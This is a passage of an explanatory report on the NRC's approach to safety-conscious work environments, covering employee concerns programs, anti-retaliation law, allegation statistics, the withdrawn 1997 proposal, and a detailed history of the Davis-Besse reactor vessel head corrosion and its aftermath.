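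The program also reports to senior managers on the status of its cases and any patterns in them. Five complaints from one department in three months would deserve their attention even if the investigator could confirm none of them. The NRC suggests watching the share of concerns that arrive anonymously, the backlog, and the number of allegations people take to the NRC compared with the number they raise inside the company. None of these measures is sufficient alone. If nobody visits the office, for instance, workers may be comfortable raising all their concerns with their supervisors, or they may think that the coordinator will reveal who they are.

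In 1997 the NRC listed signs that an employee concerns program is failing: people wait a long time for an answer or never get one, someone breaches their confidentiality, or nobody follows up on what they reported. A licensee can have a hotline, an office and posters and still have these problems. Davis-Besse had an ombudsman program while acid was corroding its reactor vessel head. According to the 1996 policy, visible support from management and workers' opinion of the program seem to matter most.

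### Two legal protections

If the supervisor finds out who complained and has the mechanic fired, two legal provisions apply. An NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, prohibits retaliation and lets the agency punish it. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 lets the mechanic seek a personal remedy through the Department of Labor.

| | 10 CFR 50.7 | Section 211 |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The NRC | The Department of Labor |
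| Main purpose | To penalise retaliation and deter others | To put right the harm to the worker |
| Possible result | Civil or criminal action against the employer or the person responsible | Restored pay and benefits, for example |

The NRC doesn't obtain remedies for individuals, so a worker who complains only to the NRC may see the agency fine his employer and still be out of a job. He can seek a remedy for himself from the Department of Labor at the same time. Whistleblower laws in other fields, including those for AI workers, may provide only penalties for the employer or only remedies for the worker.

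The law covers what the NRC calls protected activities. These include telling an employer or the NRC about a possible violation, asking the NRC to take action against the employer, testifying before Congress, and refusing to do something unlawful after telling the employer why it is unlawful. Helping someone else do these things also counts. According to the NRC's 2005 guidance, a harmful change in a person's pay or conditions is retaliation if the protected activity was at least part of the reason.

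These cases are difficult because employers rarely write down their reason for punishing someone, and the mechanic's supervisor will say that he was a poor worker. The guidance therefore advises senior managers to review such decisions before they take effect. They should ask whether the supervisor is in an unexplained hurry, whether the licensee has treated similar cases the same way, and whether the person's earlier appraisals fit the proposed punishment.

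A legal remedy can also take a long time. According to the NRC's 1997 description of the Labor Department's process, a dismissed worker could provisionally get his pay and benefits back only after an administrative law judge had ruled in his favour. The NRC's answer was the "holding period", in which the employer keeps paying the worker while it looks into his complaint. The 1996 policy describes this as voluntary, and the debate over making it compulsory peaked in 1997.

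### How the NRC handles an allegation

The mechanic can also take his concern directly to the NRC, where it becomes an allegation, which the agency defines as an unverified claim of impropriety or inadequacy in regulated work. According to slides by Hawkins (2025), an NRC allegation coordinator, a concern need not describe a potential violation. The NRC's allegation staff receive the concern, and an allegation review board decides what to do. The board can send inspectors or technical reviewers, ask the licensee for information, pass the matter to another agency, or refer it to the NRC's Office of Investigations if it involves retaliation or a wilful violation. The NRC writes to the mechanic to acknowledge his concern.

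Asking the licensee is delicate because the mechanic went to the NRC to avoid his managers. In 1996, Taylor described the policy as referring as many allegations to licensees as possible, based on the view that they should be able to address safety problems themselves. Before referring an allegation, the staff considered whether doing so would expose the person or hamper an investigation, and whether the licensee had already mishandled the matter. NEI wanted the NRC to notify the licensee promptly of every concern, and the staff refused.

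A worker who complains of retaliation must present facts from which one could reasonably infer that it occurred, which the NRC calls a prima facie showing. He must show that he engaged in a protected activity, that he suffered adverse action, that those responsible knew about the activity, and that it was at least part of their reason. If he succeeds, the NRC can offer mediation between him and the employer before it opens an investigation.

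The latest full figures come from the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024. They cover reactors and materials licensees, which include fuel factories, hospitals and distributors of products such as smoke detectors. An allegation typically contains one to three concerns.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 268 | 261 |
| Reactor allegations substantiated | 26% | 18% |
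| Materials allegations substantiated | 56% | 39% |
| Reactor discrimination concerns with a prima facie showing | 39% | 41% |

Over five years, the NRC substantiated about 22% of reactor concerns and 47% of materials concerns. Even at the lower rate, the channel is useful, because the substantiated concerns presumably often involved problems that the licensee had missed or had not dealt with. Some of the unsubstantiated concerns may also have been true but impossible to prove. The 2024 figure for materials may still change, because the NRC had not closed every case.

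By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation complaints it received in 2024. This is partly because investigations can take up to a year, and most of the cases that warranted one were still open. But of the few closed cases that had passed the prima facie test, 83% ended because the worker withdrew after the NRC had offered mediation or an investigation. The figures don't show whether these workers had found another job, settled privately or given up. Eight offers of mediation in 2024 led to an agreement to mediate, and one mediated case, from an earlier year's allegation, ended in a settlement.

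The NRC's Office of Investigations opened 90 cases in the year to September 2025, 9% more than the year before, and closed 98, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026). Investigations of retaliation increased but remained well below their pre-pandemic level.

The NRC also uses allegations to judge whole workplaces. It says a chilling effect occurs when an event or decision leads people to think that someone is discouraging safety concerns. When this affects several people or a whole group, the agency calls it a chilled work environment. In 2024, 79% of the chilling effect concerns came from the NRC's southeastern region, and 30% of those were about one plant, Saint Lucie in Florida. The NRC substantiated allegations of a chilled work environment in that plant's operations department, which runs the reactor.

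The NRC found that people in a department at Saint Lucie were afraid to speak up. Yet the site doesn't appear in the NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received*, which lists the reactor sites that had prima facie complaints of retaliation between January 2022 and June 2026. A regulator that watched only for retaliation would have missed the problem.

### The 1997 proposal and its withdrawal

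The NRC had tried to address this kind of problem in February 1997 by asking for comments on a plan to go beyond the policy statement. A review of the Millstone plant in Connecticut and allegation data from across the industry had suggested that some licensees were not maintaining the environment that the policy described. The agency also believed that repairing a workplace after trust had collapsed was much harder than noticing the decline early.

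The draft text began with a duty: licensees "shall establish and maintain" a safety-conscious work environment. It then listed warning signs, which included official findings of retaliation, a sharp rise in complaints of harassment, and a rise in technical allegations to the NRC while workers made less use of the licensee's own program. If the executive director concluded from such signs that a licensee had failed, the NRC could order it to do one or more of these things:

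- set up an employee concerns program;
- commission an independent survey of its workforce;
- create an independent group to oversee its efforts;
- adopt a holding period policy.

Civil penalties were available as well. Licensees that did well on their own would have faced none of these orders.

The holding period attracted the strongest objections. Under the draft, if a worker claimed that his employer had punished him for raising a concern, the employer would maintain his pay and benefits until it had investigated and told him its decision. He would then have two weeks to complain to the Department of Labor, and if he did, the payments would continue until the department made its first finding. He would not have to repay the money if he lost. The NRC acknowledged that some workers might abuse this and that employers might find it unfair, but thought it justified at a site where trust had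 broken down. It also asked for views on a broader version that would require every licensee to adopt a holding period and survey its workers periodically.

The agency received 31 comments, 18 of them from companies that ran reactors. Callan (1997) told the commissioners in *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments* that almost all the commenters thought the NRC already had the powers it needed. NEI called the plan an "unjustified radical departure from existing policy". It argued that the warning signs would lead to subjective judgements, and that a compulsory holding period was outside the NRC's jurisdiction and intruded on a company's management of its staff. The Union of Concerned Scientists, often a critic of the industry, also opposed the plan and wanted the existing rules enforced rigorously and consistently.

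One union, Local 97 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, supported the proposal and said the current regulations were inadequate. Another commenter, Cheney & Associates, thought the measures might work to some extent but resembled earlier ones, which had failed because neither the government nor the companies respected them. It preferred criminal sanctions for people who failed to report a problem they had identified.

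The Commission accepted the majority's view, and the NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment; Withdrawal of Proposal* (1998) ended the plan that February. The agency wanted the flexibility to treat each case separately, with tools that ranged from meetings with management to orders and chilling effect letters. In these letters, it publicly tells a licensee that its workers appear reluctant to raise concerns. It noted that a licensee whose workers were afraid to speak might also be violating Criterion XVI. It left the holding period voluntary, citing legal doubts and the potential for abuse.

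The NRC kept the warning signs in a weaker form. Callan had argued that the agency should take an interest before a case of retaliation was proven, and most commissioners agreed to keep watching for signs of decline. Commissioner Diaz disagreed. According to the NRC's record of the vote, he thought the agency should spend its resources on more urgent licensing work.

### Expectation or binding rule

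Part of the case for leaving the environment as an expectation rather than a rule is that, as the staff held in Taylor's paper, managers have to cultivate it from within and prescriptive requirements can't produce it. An inspector can confirm that a plant has a hotline more easily than whether a mechanic would dare to call it. A rule could also lead some managers to discourage allegations if a rise in allegations counted against the licensee.

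In the same debate, the National Nuclear Safety Network argued by contrast that the NRC needed no policy statement, only strict enforcement, with automatic sanctions for individuals like those for workers who fail the industry's fitness-for-duty rules. The staff replied that a drug test gives a clear result, while proof of retaliation is almost always circumstantial and requires a complex investigation. This is a fair answer, but it also weakens the case for relying on the ban on retaliation, as the Union of Concerned Scientists and most of the industry recommended a year later, because it means the ban is hard to enforce. The ban also does nothing for a mechanic who never spoke up, because nobody retaliated against him.

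In 2005 the NRC was still finding weaknesses in the work environment "at all types of facilities" that it regulated, which suggests that the expectation alone had not been enough. This doesn't prove that the 1997 rule would have worked, and Cheney & Associates had given a plausible reason to doubt that it would.

Both sides tended to treat the choice as all or nothing. A duty to maintain a good environment is vague, and NEI was right that inspectors would have to judge it subjectively. But inspectors could check more specific duties from the records, such as hiring an outside firm to survey the workforce every two years or giving a written answer to every identifiable person who raises a concern. Even if a licensee ignored the survey results, an inspector could ask what managers had done about them. The broader version of the 1997 plan, with periodic surveys at every site, came close to this.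 For large sites, adding a short list of checkable duties to a general expectation looks better than relying on the expectation alone, and the NRC could exempt the small firms for which such duties would be impractical.

The NRC can already order a single licensee to adopt measures like these, as it did at Millstone in 1996. It tends to do so after the workforce has lost trust in its managers, when the measures are least likely to work quickly.

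### What remained in force in December 2026

The NRC's 1996 policy statement and RIS 2005-18 appear to have remained in effect in December 2026. In 2025 the NRC announced, in a banner on its web page about the safety-conscious work environment, that it was rescinding or revising guidance posted there to comply with Executive Orders 14151 and 14168, which concern federal diversity programs and gender. The banner applied only to guidance on "diversity, equity, inclusion, or gender-related" matters that conflicted with the orders, and neither document is guidance of that kind. By 1 December 2025 the NRC had removed the banner, and the page still cited both documents.

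The two legal protections have a firmer basis. Section 211 is an act of Congress, which an agency can't repeal. The NRC could change section 50.7 only by amending its regulations, but it is revising many of them under Executive Order 14300. The package it proposed in July would amend Part 50, which contains section 50.7, so it is worth checking whether the final text changes the protection for workers.

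In their yearly reviews, NRC inspectors no longer have to assess whether people feel able to speak up. The agency still has its allegation data, but those come mostly from people who have already decided to speak up.

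## Davis-Besse to March 2002: warnings recorded and not acted on

Staff at Davis-Besse, a pressurised water reactor in Oak Harbor, Ohio, wrote reports about boric acid for ten years before anyone found the hole in the reactor vessel head. They found the acid on the head, on air coolers, in the filters of radiation monitors and heaped against a wall. Each time, someone offered an explanation, and the licensee, by 2002 the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), kept running the plant. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* reconstructs this history and concludes that the damage was preventable. It blames the NRC and the wider industry as well as the plant.

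### How the acid got through the steel

Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through the vessel head at Davis-Besse. Most of them carry the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Each nozzle is about four inches across, is made of a nickel alloy called Alloy 600, and is held in place by a weld at the inner surface of the head. The head is made of steel 6.63 inches thick. The coolant contains boric acid, which can corrode that steel, so a thin stainless steel lining covers the inside of the head. The designers relied on the thick steel to hold the pressure and did not count on the lining for any strength.

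Alloy 600 resists ordinary corrosion, but it can slowly crack under stress in hot reactor water. A crack along the length of a nozzle lets coolant leak out. A crack around its circumference is more dangerous because the nozzle could break off and leave an opening in the vessel. For most of the 1990s, the industry thought circumferential cracks were improbable.

Dry boric acid left by escaping coolant does little to steel, but a wet, concentrated solution can corrode it quickly. Tests that simulated leaking nozzles produced corrosion rates of around four inches a year. At half that rate, the acid would get through the Davis-Besse head in less than three and a half years. Even a very small leak can cause this corrosion. The leaks in question were too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly, and far below the one gallon a minute of unexplained leakage that its technical specifications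 allowed.

Such a leak was hard to look for. A layer of insulation sat about two inches above the top of the head, and a steel enclosure called the service structure surrounded both. Above the insulation, bolted flanges joined the nozzles to the machinery that moves the control rods. These flanges had leaked throughout the plant's life and dripped boric acid onto the head, so staff already had a harmless explanation for any deposits there. Workers could reach the head only through a row of weep holes at the base of the structure, each roughly five inches by seven. They pushed cameras, putty knives and a vacuum hose through these holes on poles, and could see the edge of the head fairly well but almost none of the centre.

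Nozzle 3, which caused the damage, was near the centre of the head. In a root cause report enclosed with FENOC's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), the company's investigators concluded that coolant had leaked through a crack in the nozzle and that the acid had probably been corroding the head for several years. The NRC task force thought the cavity began to form in the second half of the 1990s.

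Workers found the hole in the reactor head partly by luck. Inspections in February 2002 had found cracks in several nozzles, and on 5 March workers were machining the damaged part out of nozzle 3 when the machine unexpectedly turned by 15 degrees. The nozzle had tipped against its neighbour, which should be impossible for a tube held by more than six inches of steel. Workers then washed the boric acid off the head and saw the hole. An NRC inspection team (2002) described a cavity five to seven inches long and four to five inches wide, reaching down to the lining. The lining there was between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick and had bulged upwards by about an eighth of an inch. Over that area, only the lining had been holding back coolant at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. FENOC's analysis suggested that the damaged nozzles would not have failed, but if the lining had burst, the reactor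 would have started losing coolant through the top of the vessel.

### Access openings and a recommended inspection, 1990 to 1994

On 21 March 1990, the licensee's staff requested a modification to cut several large openings in the service structure so that people could inspect and clean the head properly. The licensee cancelled the request on 10 September 1992. According to the written justification, workers had cleaned the head successfully without the openings in the previous three outages, and high-powered cameras had made them unnecessary for inspection.

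That same year the plant had a warning of how badly people could misjudge the acid. On 1 March 1992, staff traced a rise in leakage to a flange on a vent pipe that ran from the vessel head to a steam generator. Acid from the leak had coated the coils of the containment air coolers, which must cool the building around the reactor even during an accident. The licensee opened a condition report (then called a "potential condition adverse to quality" report) and concluded that the coolers would still work. The engineers had assumed winter conditions. They had also assumed, without calculations or tests, that steam released in an accident would wash the coils clean.

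The licensee postponed the repair until the refuelling outage of March 1993 because it expected the leak to cause negligible corrosion. An NRC inspector later recalled that by then the acid had eaten an inch and an eighth into the metal.

In May 1993, the owners of reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer of Davis-Besse's reactor, submitted a joint safety evaluation of nozzle cracking to the NRC. They predicted that a leaking nozzle would leave a large deposit on the head, and that staff would see it in a routine inspection before corrosion used up the safety margin, which would take six years. The NRC accepted the evaluation in November and recommended closer visual inspection of the head. The evaluation's argument depended on each plant repairing leaking flanges at every outage and cleaning the head when necessary. Davis-Besse sometimes postponed flange repairs to a later outage,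 and it had no way to ensure that its procedures incorporated the assumptions in such evaluations.

An engineer at the plant noticed part of this gap. The licensee had closed its internal commitment on the subject by stating that staff would do proper visual inspections in the 1994 outage. On 17 March 1994, the engineer wrote in a condition report that this closure might have been inappropriate. The licensee closed the report on 9 May on the grounds that the NRC accepted the ordinary boric acid inspections and that the closer inspection was recommended, not required. This reading of the rules was correct, but the head still did not get the closer inspection.

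Staff asked for the access openings again on 27 May 1994. The licensee never cancelled this second request, but its Project Review Group and Work Scope Committee deferred it at least 11 times, on the grounds that safety didn't require the work and that some similar plants had not done it. The task force attributed the delay mainly to cost. Without the openings, even someone who wanted to follow the NRC's inspection recommendation could not examine the whole head through the weep holes.

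### Rust-coloured deposits in 1996 and 1998

Workers filmed the reactor vessel head during each refuelling outage. The NRC task force later compared the tapes with the flange inspections from the same outages and the explanations in the condition reports.

| Outage | Leaking flanges | Deposits on the head | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | None | A light dusting, thicker around some nozzles, with some rust-red patches | Left over from earlier operating cycles |
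| 1998 | Minor leakage | More build-up near some nozzles, and a higher proportion of red and brown | Flange leaks in earlier cycles |
| 2000 | Five suspected | Heaps that filled the gap under the insulation in places, with far more red and brown | Flange leaks |

The engineer who wrote the 1996 report did much of what a good reporter should. He recorded rust or brown deposits at nozzle 67, near the edge of the head. He wrote that staff could inspect only 50 to 60% of the head, that some boric acid remained on it, and that it was hard to tell whether this came from the flanges or from a cracked nozzle. The plant's boric acid procedure required staff to remove such deposits and evaluate the metal for corrosion.

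The licensee closed the report after nearly three years, partly because it assumed that the hot head would keep the acid dry and therefore harmless. Its evaluation focused on nozzle 67 and did not cover the centre of the head, which nobody had been able to see.

In 1998 the licensee attributed the deposits to old leaks because some of the deposits were rust-coloured. But boric acid is white, so the colour more plausibly came from iron in corroding steel. Staff could also have doubted the flange explanation without knowing anything about nozzle cracks, because the flanges had leaked little or not at all for four years while the pile underneath them kept growing.

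### The spray valve

During the 1998 outage, staff also found that a leak had badly corroded parts of a spray valve on the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure of the primary loop. The leak resumed when the plant restarted, and the licensee judged it acceptable. The reactor shut down once in June, after a tornado, and twice in July, but the licensee left the valve unrepaired each time and fitted a device for injecting sealant. Later, workers who entered the building to check on the leak noticed that some of the nuts holding the valve together were missing.

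In October, with the reactor shut down again, the licensee found that three of the eight nuts were made of the wrong kind of steel. Acid had dissolved 30% of one, 93% of another and all of the third. An engineer compared the deposit beside the valve to a sand dune.

The licensee treated this event as serious and reported it to the NRC, which issued a violation in August 1999 for the wrong nuts and ineffective corrective action. The licensee also revised its boric acid procedure and trained staff to recognise corrosion. The training took an hour and left out some of the people who later dealt with the deposits on the vessel head. Others attended but didn't grasp that red or brown acid meant corroding steel, although the trainers had covered this and the test included a question about it.

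In May 2001, a Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons from the valve at an industry workshop. The mistakes presented included failing to recognise red and brown deposits as a sign of major damage, and leaving acid in place during inspections. The last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!" The NRC task force noted that the plant had identified these lessons in 1998 and 1999, and that all but one also applied to the vessel head. The task force thought staff should have used them to find the damage by the spring 2000 outage at the latest.

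### Air coolers and filters, 1998 to 2001

The air coolers began to clog again in the autumn of 1998. Unexplained leakage rose about tenfold in the last four months of the year. The licensee opened a condition report in November, judged the coolers operable and had a team clean them. By May 1999, workers had cleaned the coolers 17 times, entering the reactor building while the plant was running.

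The main suspected cause was a temporary change made in October 1998, when the licensee altered the discharge pipes of the pressuriser's safety valves so that any leakage from the valves went into the air of the building. This plausibly explained the leak rate, but it explained the acid less well, because the valves drew steam from the top of the pressuriser, and that steam carried much less boron than the coolant did. In May 1999, the licensee restored the original pipework. The leak rate dropped but remained three to five times its earlier average, and the coolers needed 11 more cleanings before February 2002.

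Cleaning the coolers became routine. The engineer responsible told the task force that he started the paperwork for the next cleaning as soon as one was finished. Technicians scheduled other jobs to coincide with the cleanings. Once, when the pressure reading at the coolers fell below the plant's own limit, the licensee said the limit was only a guideline and relied on the 1992 evaluation, which had assumed winter conditions.

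The radiation monitors gave more specific evidence. They draw air from the reactor building through filters, partly to detect coolant leaks. Staff normally changed the filters once a month, but by May 1999 the filters were clogging so fast that the licensee planned to take each of the two sets of monitors out of service every other day, in turn, to replace its filter. A reddish-brown material had begun to collect on the filters, and a laboratory found iron oxide in it. The analysts wrote that the iron oxide was so fine that it had "probably" come from "a very small steam leak".

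The licensee opened a condition report on the iron oxide and decided to place large air filters in the building and search for leaks during the next outage, in spring 2000. During that outage, staff apparently did only the usual inspections. Before then, the licensee had moved the points where the monitors drew air, which reduced the clogging but probably also made the monitors worse at detecting leaks. It had also asked the NRC to relax the technical specifications so that the plant would be less likely to have to shut down when monitors were out of service, and the NRC agreed in November 1999.

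Two more condition reports followed in 2001. In one, staff asked for another change to the sampling points. The other concerned the frequent filter changes and mentioned a plan to find the leak, but the licensee assigned no action to make sure anyone carried it out. Between 1998 and 2002, the monitors went out of service hundreds of times. None of the three condition reports on them addressed the possibility that the monitors were detecting a leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, which would have required an immediate shutdown.

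### The unfinished cleaning of April 2000

On 6 April 2000, at the start of the outage, an engineer partly filled in an inspection checklist after finding red and brown deposits coming out of the weep holes. The accompanying condition report described leakage an inch and a half thick on the side of the head and about 15 gallons of acid, with photographs attached. The engineer recorded that corrosion was present and that the leakage was new since the last outage, and recommended a detailed inspection. Nobody completed the checklist. Some engineers told the task force that such checklists had little value and that people usually left them unfinished.

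The crew that filmed the head was astonished. On the soundtrack people talk about "mountains" and "piles" of acid, and at one point the camera got stuck in a deposit. Staff also inspected the flanges and suspected five of leaking, four of which showed positive signs. They inferred that the fifth, above nozzle 3, was probably leaking too, although the only sign was acid underneath it. That acid might have come from the nozzle below, but the licensee left no record that anyone had considered this.

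Scraping and vacuuming in earlier outages had left large amounts of acid behind. The engineer responsible for the cooling system then wrote a work order to wash the head with hot pressurised water, noting in it that boric acid corrosion might occur. Some engineers worried that water could get into the gap around the nozzles and start new corrosion, and the licensee could not produce a record of how it had resolved this concern. A senior manager who saw the film of the uncleaned head approved the use of water and then had no further involvement.

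Workers washed the head on 28 April. After one day someone removed the equipment without consulting the engineer leading the job, and workers moved the head back to the reactor the same day, as scheduled. Thick deposits remained on the centre of the head. Some managers knew this, and one said the schedule had been a factor in the decision not to finish the cleaning.

The plant's records made the cleaning look more successful than it was. The completed work order stated that workers had cleaned the head "without deviations". On 29 April, a staff newsletter announced that the head had been successfully cleaned for the first time in the plant's history, and some employees concluded that it was clean. In a second condition report, the licensee blamed the deposits on leaking flanges and stated that an inspection after the washing had found no damage. The task force found no evidence that anyone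 had examined the centre of the head at that point. The plant restarted and ran for almost two more years.

### Why the corrective action program did not stop it

In August 2002, FENOC presented its investigation of management and human performance at a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting* (2002). Lew Myers, FENOC's chief operating officer, called the corrective action program "the lifeline of a management program" and said that the plant had not graded condition reports properly or done the right safety analysis of them. Engineers had often settled on the first explanation they thought of, which in many cases suited production.

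The NRC task force also found that the plant had classified some significant problems as routine, though it seldom gives the grade of an individual report. With a routine grade, the licensee did not have to evaluate the cause under Criterion XVI and could treat the acid as a cleaning job. It regarded removing acid from the head as decontamination. Before the 2000 outage, radiation protection staff led the work, usually without detailed instructions.

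Managers at Davis-Besse believed until 2002 that their program worked well, perhaps because staff wrote reports, owners answered them and the coolers got cleaned. But the plant kept few records of acid leaks and didn't look for trends. The latest report on the coolers would have seemed plausible on its own. Someone would have had to compare it with the reports on the filters and the vessel head to see how badly the explanations fitted together.

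The plant also had fewer people to do that kind of reading. The engineering department shrank from 218 people in 1991 to 123 in 2001, and its operating and maintenance budget fell by almost 60% after inflation. Eleven of the 21 engineers responsible for particular systems had less than three years' experience in the role. Three engineers were successively responsible for the reactor coolant system between 1995 and 2002, so none of them saw the deposits grow through all three outages while in that job. The coordinator of the boric acid program was also responsible for the emergency cooling systems, several sumps and, for a time, the spent fuel pool.

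The licensee often assigned a problem to the person who had reported it. Engineers and managers told the task force that people therefore did not always enter problems in the program, because a report would add to an already heavy workload. It is impossible to say how many problems went unreported for this reason, or whether any of them concerned the vessel head.

The outages made this worse. The licensee moved managers and supervisors into a temporary outage organisation and had others stand in for them. One supervisor would normally have talked to the engineer about the plan to wash the reactor head, but didn't because he was busy with his outage job.

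### The auditors and the ombudsman

The plant's quality assurance staff, whose job was to check this work independently, audited the 2000 outage and praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the head and the engineers' "noteworthy persistence". They based this finding on the condition report and had not looked at the head, watched anyone clean it or viewed the videotapes. Their audit therefore presented the department's own account as an independent finding.

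An internal group of safety engineers had done somewhat better when it reviewed the search for leaks in August 1999. It criticised a lack of ownership and the way staff had classified the leak rate, but thought the overall response appropriate. The next search, in spring 2000, was less thorough. The licensee disbanded the group that year and gave its duties to quality assurance. In 2001 another oversight body, the Nuclear Review Board, observed that an active coolant leak was fouling the air coolers, which the staff already knew.

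Davis-Besse also had an ombudsman program, its version of an employee concerns program. The task force learned of a concern about how thoroughly workers had cleaned the head in 2000. Under the program's procedure, the ombudsman should have handled it as a formal concern, but the task force found no record of it in his files or contact list. If he had opened a case, an investigator could have asked to see the videotape, and the licensee would have had to respond.

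In 1998 a worker who had to replace a fan bearing in one of the air coolers went to the ombudsman because he feared breathing in paint dust and "boron crystal dust" without a respirator. The investigators confirmed the presence of boric acid on the cooler but did not find out where it had come from. This was perhaps understandable, since the worker had raised a health concern. Under the NRC's current recommendations, the ombudsman's office would also have referred the boric acid to the corrective action program as a technical problem.

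### What the NRC missed

The NRC had known about the leakage for years. In 1999, its inspectors at the plant discussed it in five successive reports, and in the last they wrote that the source of the corrosion products was still unknown. Their supervisor repeatedly mentioned the coolers and the filters in his daily log over about three years, but he accepted the licensee's explanations as plausible and did not ask for a special inspection. The leak rate never exceeded the legal limit.

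At the start of the 2000 outage, the senior inspector at the site learned of boric acid on the vessel head. He did not follow it up or tell his supervisor. He remembered white crystals, but not many, and he expected the plant to deal with them because he had inspected how it handled a spray valve problem the year before and had been satisfied. The condition report, with its photographs of red deposits, was available to him, but he wasn't sure afterwards which report he had read.

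The February 2001 inspection of the corrective action program, the first in two and a half years, was another chance to investigate the leakage. The inspection team chose its samples from a list of shortened report descriptions. The entry for the April 2000 report mentioned boric acid leaking from the weep holes but not the colour, the thickness or the 15 gallons, and the team passed over it. Reading thousands of reports in full would have been impractical, but nobody in the NRC's regional office had suggested that the team look at the leakage.

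The NRC had few inspectors at the plant. From November 1998 to October 1999, when the coolers and filters were at their worst, it had one resident inspector at Davis-Besse instead of two. It spent 1,422 hours on inspection there in 1999, against an average of 2,558 for single-reactor sites in the region. Three other plants in the region had been in long shutdowns for poor performance and took up much of the NRC managers' attention. Davis-Besse's reputation as a good performer helped justify the light inspection, which made the NRC less likely to discover that the reputation was wrong.

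When the NRC accepted the industry's safety evaluation in 1993, it did not check whether plants were fixing flanges and cleaning heads as the evaluation assumed. It had an optional procedure for inspecting boric acid programs, but inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. The agency cancelled the procedure in September 2001 because so few people used it. The agency also had the test results showing corrosion of four inches a year, but most of its staff did not know about them.

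In spring 2001, operators at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found extensive cracks running around several nozzles, which removed the industry's main reason for calm. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FENOC wanted to wait until its refuelling outage in spring 2002. By the end of November, every other Babcock & Wilcox reactor had found nozzle cracks of some kind, and NRC staff thought it very likely that Davis-Besse had them too. They drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year.

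FENOC then supplied more information, and the two sides compromised. On 4 December, the NRC agreed to let the plant run until 16 February 2002. FENOC promised to lower the temperature of the head in the meantime and then to examine every nozzle with methods that could find cracks inside the metal. The NRC's letter contained almost none of the analysis behind the decision. The people the task force interviewed said the agency had weighed the chance that a nozzle would break off in the extra seven weeks, but had not considered that acid might be corroding the head. A few staff members disagreed with the decision, mainly because they distrusted the models of crack growth.

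The NRC made this decision with poor information. The task force found that FENOC's submissions did not match the plant's own records on several points, including the amount of acid on the head and how much of the head staff had been able to inspect. FENOC showed the agency still pictures of clean nozzles but not the tape of the washing. It did disclose in its presentations that deposits hid some nozzles, and one manager said he had told NRC staff that some acid remained. The submissions later led to prosecutions. The task force thought that accurate answers might have led to the discovery a few months earlier.

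The draft order would have stopped the reactor only seven weeks earlier, when the hole was presumably almost as deep. The missed opportunities of 1999 and 2000 probably mattered more, because the NRC then had time to act and its resident inspectors already knew most of the relevant facts. The compromise did include the examination that led to the discovery of the tilting nozzle and then the cavity.

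### Fear, workload and leakage that people were used to

Engineers reported the acid in 1992, 1994, 1996, 1998, 1999, 2000 and 2001, several of them in blunt terms. One wrote that corrosion was present, and another joked about red deposits in front of people from other companies. Little in this history suggests that staff hid the acid from their managers for fear of punishment. If fear had been the main problem, the record would probably omit the worst facts, but it includes them, usually with an inadequate evaluation.

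This evidence is limited because the NRC task force mainly set out to find what had gone wrong at the NRC, and it didn't survey the workforce about retaliation. Inspectors who visited in February 2001 had commented favourably on the plant's safety-conscious work environment, but the task force considered the NRC's guidance for such assessments inadequate, so the inspectors' praise counts for little. It is a bad sign that the concern is missing from the ombudsman's files, whatever the reason. Someone who writes condition reports freely can still be afraid to tell an outage manager that the head is not going back on the reactor today, and that fear would leave few traces in the documents.

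Familiarity with leaks explains more of the failure to act. Flanges had always leaked at Davis-Besse, so acid on the head was normal, and the licensee needed strong evidence to believe it came from anywhere else. The licensee also thought dry acid was harmless, which made the deposits seem unimportant. The NRC and the rest of the industry shared this belief, so it would be unfair to blame it on carelessness at one plant. But staff at Davis-Besse had better reason than most to doubt it, having lost an inch of steel in 1993 and three nuts in 1998 to leaks they had expected to be harmless.

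The schedule and the workload then discouraged people from testing the explanation. A proper search for the leak required time during an outage, when each extra day delayed the restart, while workers could clean the coolers with the plant running. An overworked engineer could close a report in an afternoon by citing flange leaks. Disproving that explanation would have required access openings, a clean head and a good deal of support from managers. Workload also kept some people from reporting problems, because they had to repair whatever they reported. This had the same effect on the record as fear would have had, but it called for a different remedy, which was to stop assigning repairs to the people who reported the problems.

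These causes are hard to separate, since a manager who is used to leaks will see no reason to delay a restart over one, but the events of April 2000 give some idea of their relative weight. The licensee had the photographs, a written recommendation for a detailed inspection and an engineer who wanted the head washed. Somebody needed to give him another day or two and then insist on a visual inspection of the bare metal in the centre. A more outspoken workforce might have produced a third condition report, but the licensee would probably have blamed the flanges again.

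## Davis-Besse after March 2002: restart, penalties and the dispute over causes

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. On 13 March 2002, eight days after the nozzle tipped against the one beside it, the NRC sent FENOC a letter listing six commitments the company had to meet before restarting the reactor. These included preserving the damaged metal as evidence, determining the root cause, and checking the whole reactor coolant system for similar corrosion.

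### The oversight panel and the restart checklist

At the end of April the NRC put the plant under a special oversight panel, which replaced the routine system of inspection and assessment. The panel issued a restart checklist in August and revised it three times. The NRC's *EA-03-214* (2004), the letter that approved the restart, lists more than a dozen special inspections, on subjects from the emergency cooling system to the accuracy of what FENOC had told the agency. By February 2004 the agency had held over 70 public meetings about the plant, according to slides from the NRC (2004).

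FENOC replaced the damaged steel fairly easily by installing a vessel head from Midland, a cancelled plant in Michigan. The extent-of-condition review was harder because it grew to cover every system in the containment that held boric acid or might have been exposed to it. NRC inspectors found that FENOC had started these checks without acceptance criteria and with poorly trained staff, and the company had to correct both.

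FENOC also had to explain why its organisation had missed the damage. Besides the technical root cause report, it produced seven assessments on subjects including quality assurance, engineering, the operations department's lack of influence, the safety review board and corporate management. NRC inspectors compared every cause in these documents with the list of corrective actions and found at least one action for each.

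### A corrective action program that was still weak

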